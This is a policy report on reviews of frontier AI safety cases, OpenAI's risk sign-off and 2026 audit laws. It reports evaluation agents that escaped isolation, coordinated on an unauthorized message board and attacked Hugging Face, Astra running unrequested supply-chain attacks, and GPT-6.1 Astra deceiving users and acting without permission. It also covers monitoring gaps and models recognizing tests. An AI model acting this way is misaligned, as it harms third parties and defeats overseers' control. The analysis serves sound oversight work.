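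Two reviewers next looked for defeaters. Each took one branch of the argument and then criticized the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which Phuong and colleagues had already identified.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, arguing that the safety case relied unjustifiably on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organization that runs it. In all three, the team argued that Google DeepMind hadn't shown that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, without trying to prove that it would.

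Four person-months is little work for a company of Google's size, but the review came far too late to affect the release. Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The review appeared almost a year after the safety case, when Gemini 3 Pro was already out.

A faster review looks possible, because the reviewers had already listed many of the main concerns after their first reading. They said that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case and asked for the missing information before doing the detailed work.

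### What the test results supported

The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave their ratings in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
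| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The ratings are lower for claims about real use than for claims about the tests. As with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model could easily have produced it too. A model could do badly on these tests and still become stealthy when given the tools, memory and longer tasks that the tests left out.

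The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked for much the same behavior, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. A model that fails to act on a fact about its situation may also still know the fact.

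The model also might not need much situational awareness of its own. If an employee's prompt describes the company's network and security rules, the model doesn't have to discover them. The safety argument then depends on stealth alone.

### A claim without clear limits

The safety case never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold they could check, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

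The reviewers also couldn't tell who would use the model. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Google Cloud. A mistake in those products could affect billions of people.

The main claim was also broader in the diagram of the argument than in the text. The text was about harm through scheming, while the diagram stated that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The coding agent that causes an outage is irrelevant to the narrower claim but a serious problem for the broader one. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. The broader claim therefore depends heavily on whether oversight would prevent such harm.

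### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counterexamples

In their diagram, Phuong and colleagues state that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers responded mainly by citing two accidents. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

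Knight Capital is a poor counterexample because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's failure meets the threshold and contradicts the premise as written. Google DeepMind could reply that a day of crashed computers does not "significantly harm humanity", but nobody can settle the point without a definition of that phrase.

A stronger reply is that both were accidents. An engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to hide, so these cases don't directly show how much stealth a saboteur needs. But they do show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A model that made such a change on purpose would have to stay hidden only until the change took effect, not for months.

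The accidents don't show how likely a deliberate attempt would be to succeed. Suppose a company's checks stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous changes. Someone who made a single attempt, hidden no better than an honest engineer's mistake, would almost certainly fail. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 percent. Phuong and colleagues had themselves noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people do, and so may need less stealth.

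The reviewers mentioned a better example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a fairly junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid huge unauthorized positions from people whose job was to check his actions. He was trying to make money, not to harm the bank. Staff had also failed to pursue alerts from the bank's controls, so the case suggests weak oversight more than extraordinary stealth.

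Together, the examples show that the stealth premise is too strong as written, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such a disaster, and the reviewers didn't claim otherwise.

### Known doubts and an unnamed risk acceptor

Phuong and colleagues found defeaters that they called important, but they still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. They didn't estimate the risk from any of these defeaters or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers could only assume that Google DeepMind had accepted the risk, whereas in a US weapons program a named official would have had to sign to accept it.

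Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17. The company still listed it as the latest version in late July. Under the framework, "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security systems.

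The framework doesn't say who belongs to that governance function. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no job title or committee. Anthropic at least names the two positions whose holders sign its risk reports. A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objected that the framework doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also lets Google DeepMind decide when to involve outsiders.

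The framework has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when it could, without protections, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, are for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind made stealth and situational awareness a tracked level, which a model reaches when it has enough of both that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

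The company requires a safety case only at a critical level. It periodically assesses the residual risk of a model that reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. If the company's capability assessment places a model below every threshold, the model counts as acceptable. In its 2025 safety case, the company argued that Gemini lacked dangerous abilities, so the framework would not require such a document today, even though its glossary refers readers to the 2025 paper for more on safety cases.

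This leaves a gap where the evidence is weakest. Deciding that a model is below a threshold means inferring that it lacks an ability because it failed the tests, and the reviewers found that inference poorly supported. A written argument would be as useful there as it is above the threshold, because if the decision is wrong, nobody goes on to assess the model's residual risk.

### Was it only research?

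Google DeepMind can reasonably object that the reviewers judged a research paper as if it were the basis for a release. The reviewers acknowledged that they had applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used the case to make one. In one counter-case, they noted that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion, which no developer could demonstrate for a current AI model. They also praised the paper for its clear argument and for publishing its tests, and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

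The dates partly support the defense. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). The safety case appeared in May. Google DeepMind may have had the results earlier, but no published argument of this kind supported the launch.

Other evidence suggests that the company used the argument for more than research. The June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarizes the model and its tests, cites the safety case. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind repeated the argument and ran the tests again. The company called this work exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk, although it had said in September that its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

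But the November report also describes a finding by outside testers that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company was using the 2025 argument to decide how seriously to take evidence about a model it was releasing.

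Google DeepMind's conclusion may well have been right, and it did have other evidence. Outside testers who studied sabotage of AI research found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at it than earlier models, but still inconsistent on complex tasks and unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

The defense is therefore persuasive for the May 2025 paper but much weaker for the November report. A research team can publish an unfinished argument and invite criticism, but once a company relies on that argument to dismiss a warning about a model it is releasing, someone has to address the open defeaters or accept the risk they pose. The reviewers recommended that developers state in each safety case which decision it supports and whether it is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research.

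## OpenAI's internal sign-off and the events of 2026

Google DeepMind doesn't say publicly who accepts the risk from a new model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates the risk acceptor, and describes the reports and advice he should get first. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that had reached the framework's highest danger level, less than two months after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

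### From test results to the chief executive's decision

The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case set their financial threshold at $1 billion, so a disaster that caused $100 billion in damage could still fall below OpenAI's threshold.

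The decision to release a model goes through six steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. They try to test a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, because an attacker might get around the refusals.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for more evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a laboratory study.
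3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests better ones or a more limited release.
5. Altman or his designee makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk.
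6. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The Safeguards Report must cover both malicious users and misaligned models. OpenAI can argue that malicious users are contained because the model refuses to help, monitors catch abuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably follows instructions or can't access anything it could damage. The framework suggests evidence for each claim, such as how often experts manage to trick the model, but doesn't specify what results are good enough. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be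 enough.

The Safety Advisory Group is not very independent of Altman, whom it advises. Altman or his designee appoints its chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can make decisions without its participation. The group is also expected to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The board is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to review any decision before a release. Outside testers take part only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available.

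### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. The exercise's safety depended on the agents staying isolated, an assumption nobody had tested under these conditions. Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

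Gill warned that a test may have its own hazards. The framework treats evaluations as a source of evidence about danger, but in this case the evaluation itself did the damage. The victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI had been relying heavily on isolation because its monitoring had gaps. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had concentrated monitoring on employees' use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, but had not monitored all of the other runs in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, its public products had better safeguards than its internal evaluations.

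#### What the inquiries found

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published reports on August 26. The reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

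The message board made the agents' chances of causing trouble dependent on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a gap in its confinement. If the agents are separate, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one finds a gap, but on average only about one will. If they can exchange messages, one agent can share its discovery with all the others. A safety argument that treats them as separate trials would therefore badly underestimate the harm they could do.

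The title of METR's report describes an inquiry into the agents. The Nimrod review was broader because it also examined which managers had signed the safety case and why. Outside investigators also have to rely on OpenAI for most records of what happened on its computers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report. The stated reason was apparently that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Zvi took no position on whether the firings were justified, but thought they could discourage other employees from talking to outside reviewers. That seems likely, and it would be a serious loss, because METR's reviews of Anthropic improved when employees answered questions about what the reports had left out.

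### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI's staff found that the cyber abilities of Astra, an unreleased model, had advanced sharply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company had decided the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools inside the company.

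After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of attacks using known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In trials led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

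This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, because a model that succeeds at an attack has the ability to carry it out. OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence to show that its safeguards were good enough, and that evidence was weaker.

In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on software that detects misuse and on stricter rules for accounts it considers risky.

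OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But even if OpenAI ran 300 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 1 percent by the rule of three, or 12 agents in a group of 1,200. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra recognized that it was being tested.

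#### The sign-off and the restricted release

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard in its framework. The announcement attributes this judgment to "we" and doesn't say who accepted the residual risk or mention the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designee.

The rollout began on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity work, with a program for defenders to follow. Limiting access makes the safety argument easier, much as a ban on flying near towns does for a drone, because OpenAI no longer has to argue that everyone can safely use Astra's full abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including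 work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Before the release, outsiders could read OpenAI's summary of its tests and its promise to publish more detail in a "system card" at launch. The framework requires OpenAI to publish its results and its reasons for a release, but lets the company summarize or redact them. It doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Safeguards Report or the group's recommendation.

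#### A rulebook that arrived too late

Two statements in the April 2025 framework matter for Astra. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also said that at that level it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

In May, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). On August 18, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a new version by December, three months after it released Astra.

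OpenAI can reply that it held back Astra's riskiest training and explained its new safeguards in public posts. Those steps serve much of the rule's purpose. But OpenAI was setting the standard for a Critical model while deciding whether Astra met it. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have set a stricter standard a year earlier, with no product waiting.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind the process in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

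### A British test with the opposite result

On September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported less reassuring results from its tests of a pre-release version of Astra. The institute ran the tests in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber misuse classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

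| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts to attack surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute: completed attacks on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and said it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. The British result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it counts completed attacks and Astra is better at completing them. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 60 percent of the British runs and succeeded in one in ten attempts, while Astra tried in 30 percent and nearly always succeeded. Sol would complete an attack in 6 percent of runs and Astra in almost 30 percent.

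But Astra must have tried in at least 29.2 percent of the runs, so OpenAI's result of zero doesn't hold in every setting. A more capable model can also be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, because more of its bad actions succeed.

The institute tested a pre-release version with the classifiers off, so it didn't measure how often the released product would carry out such an attack. It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI had the result when it approved Astra. If it did, it should have told customers about the result on September 1, alongside the zero.

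### Safety cases before training continues

On September 20 another OpenAI model got limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that pause OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

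Several senior managers would review each document, and any one of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

This gives internal critics more power than the Preparedness Framework does, since the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group only make recommendations. It resembles the Pentagon's rule that any of three senior officials can block an autonomous weapon. But the veto holders all work for the developer, and the research head may want the run to continue more than anyone else. It isn't publicly clear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

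The guidelines also cover the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several recommendations:

- Check the training data, and penalize models that find ways to cheat on their tasks.
- Measure how often models recognize that they are in a test, and set levels at which this should block further progress.
- Keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its plans.
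- Store records of what agents do in a form that can't be altered.
- Repeatedly attack the systems that confine the model, to find gaps before the model does.

The last recommendation would have tested the assumption that failed in July. The third deals with a problem METR had raised at Anthropic, where training may have put pressure on the model's reasoning.

Because OpenAI must write the safety case before training continues, it can still change the model in response. This addresses Feakins and colleagues' objection to safety arguments assembled at the end. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would still need a separate argument for using the model internally or selling it.

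OpenAI quickly put part of the proposal into practice. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company can also stop a research task within 35 seconds of an order to do so. These are improvements since July, but the public can't see the safety cases or learn how many OpenAI has rejected.

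OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review at each move from research to internal use to public release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the framework, under which the group reviews the reports on every covered release. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions at earlier stages. A new version of the framework would show whether it does.

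### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes the newspaper's account of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

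A company that assesses its own models had therefore declined to approve one shortly before its planned release, while competitors were selling strong models. This case is evidence against the claim that self-assessment always ends in approval.

The case is weaker evidence about hard decisions. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder case would be a model that customers love but whose risks fall mostly on other people. Astra came closer to that, and OpenAI released it with restrictions.

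The concerns Jain described were also about a decline from the previous model. A decline is much easier to establish than whether a model is safe enough, since testers only have to run the same tests on both models. But a model as risky as GPT-6 Astra would pass such a comparison. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later GPT-6 models, so it rejected only this version. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

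### What the insiders saw and what they missed

The best argument for self-assessment is that insiders can act on early evidence. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it, before any outsider could have tested the model at length. It also paused training twice in three months, at considerable cost. Its own researchers found the problems with GPT-6.1. An outside agency would need close access to a company's daily work to do as well.

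But the insiders had also designed the July evaluation and left it without full monitoring. People who build a system tend to share assumptions about it, and another internal signature wouldn't have helped if the signer also took isolation for granted. An outside reviewer with METR's checklist could have asked what would happen if the agents could communicate. The British result on Astra is similar, since outsiders chose a different test and got a very different answer.

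OpenAI has started to give more outsiders access. In November it agreed on short assessments by four organizations, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted a researcher who called their access very narrow. Zvi pointed out none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such a check would be useful because, after Astra, the public couldn't tell how the company had applied its rule about halting development.

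On November 30 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building a model beyond each limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behavior. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. This is a fair point, because a company shouldn't lose customers for stopping when its own safeguards fail.

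The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a rival that doesn't trust them has little reason to stop at the same limit.

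## Laws and proposals for outside review of frontier AI

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders review a model, what the outsiders see and when they start. Illinois and the European Union have begun to make some of those decisions, and California has started to regulate the reviewers.

### The annual audit in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires an annual audit. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called the audit a significant step beyond both. Advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

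The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 arithmetic operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the act's rules on frameworks, which include following its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe. Because the developer writes that framework, it sets much of the standard that the auditor applies, and a company that promises little can pass easily.

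The act sets a minimum for what a framework covers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must be one of several kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets much higher thresholds for severe harm. An auditor could reasonably ask what OpenAI does about disasters that meet the act's threshold but not OpenAI's.

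Companies often object that outside review would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Illinois gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted copies of whatever the company publishes under the act, but the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are fair for documents but work less well for data, because an auditor who can't take a copy away will find it hard to rerun the company's analysis.

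The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company substantially complied. The report must explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them and their authority. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the people who accept risk, so an auditor there would have good reason to identify them. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

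An unfavorable audit can't stop a release. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

The audit also comes too late to affect most releases. Suppose an auditor spends three months examining the previous calendar year, and the company publishes the report a month later. A model released at the start of that year would have been in use for 16 months before the public learned whether the company had followed its rules.

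The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat work has an incentive to be lenient. QinetiQ was in a similar position when the Nimrod project team was its customer.

### California regulates the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

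Under the law, no developer has to hire a designated organization to assess it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". These organizations can charge market rates, but they can't accept payment that depends on their findings or let the company they assess control their conclusions.

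California hasn't settled what the auditors should measure. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency has to look at existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is slow, but probably better than writing a standard into law before anybody knows which tests work.

A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help the company in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, it is relevant, though not conclusive, that the company was audited to a recognized standard. Companies that expect to do well in an audit therefore have the most reason to volunteer, but they also need an audit least.

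An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to oversee AI development and deployment. The California State Assembly analysis of that version also described assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final text includes neither the commission nor those assessments.

The second law requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody can sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. Industry associations opposed an earlier version of the law in 2025, according to a California State Senate analysis.

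Under the final law, auditors can't seek or accept a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but the legislature's summary of the final law doesn't mention that ban. An auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it, even if nobody has discussed a job.

Illinois companies will have to start hiring auditors on the day California's designation rules are due, a year before California's registry opens. MultiState sees the Illinois delay as time to build up a profession that is still very small. Even so, auditors with little experience will do the first audits, and few outsiders will be able to judge their work.

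### Europe's rule and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* says these duties apply only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Those companies can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter.

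Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, summarizes the access these evaluators get. They can see the model's written reasoning, its internal activity as it works, and the version with the fewest safety protections. Access to that version is especially important because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. If the public product refuses to describe a dangerous virus, an evaluator who sees only that product may not learn whether the model could describe one.

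A company needs outside evaluators unless its model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the first draft, signatories would have ensured "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

The first exception saves repeated work on models that barely differ. It resembles the claim "by similarity" that the Navy's fuze panel requires programs to justify. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. But two models can have the same scores and behave differently. A coding or biology benchmark would not have shown the deceptiveness that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra.

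The second exception responds to the shortage of reviewers. Requiring a review when no competent person is free to do it would encourage someone to sign off without a real review, as QinetiQ did. But a company is also more likely to find nobody if it starts looking late or offers poor terms. A failed search doesn't make the model safer, so a company using this exception ought to demand stronger evidence from its own staff.

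The outside evaluators can't block a release, and the company uses their findings in its own decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission has more power over commercial models than any American body has, since Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The evaluators' work could give the Commission grounds to act, but probably after the release.

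Europeans may also see less of the results than people in Illinois will. Companies have to keep detailed records for at least ten years, but they have to publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks. They don't have to publish summaries for models in the "similarly safe or safer" group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### An accord with no legal force

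On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

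The accord could still help before the Illinois audits start in 2028, because a board committee that reads an outsider's report would be better informed than one that hears only from management. But a company would break no law by hiring a weak auditor or ignoring a strong one. A company also evidently doesn't need a good safety record to sign, since xAI signed two months after Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade for safety.

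Signing the accord is also unlikely to excuse a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean anything from an afternoon reviewing slides to months of work inside a company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much to trust an auditor's conclusion. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without checking.

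| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, as in the best current reviews | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some assumptions left |
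| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across systems, staff and decisions | Much the same, with less dependence on the company's honesty |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check whether the company is deceiving the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

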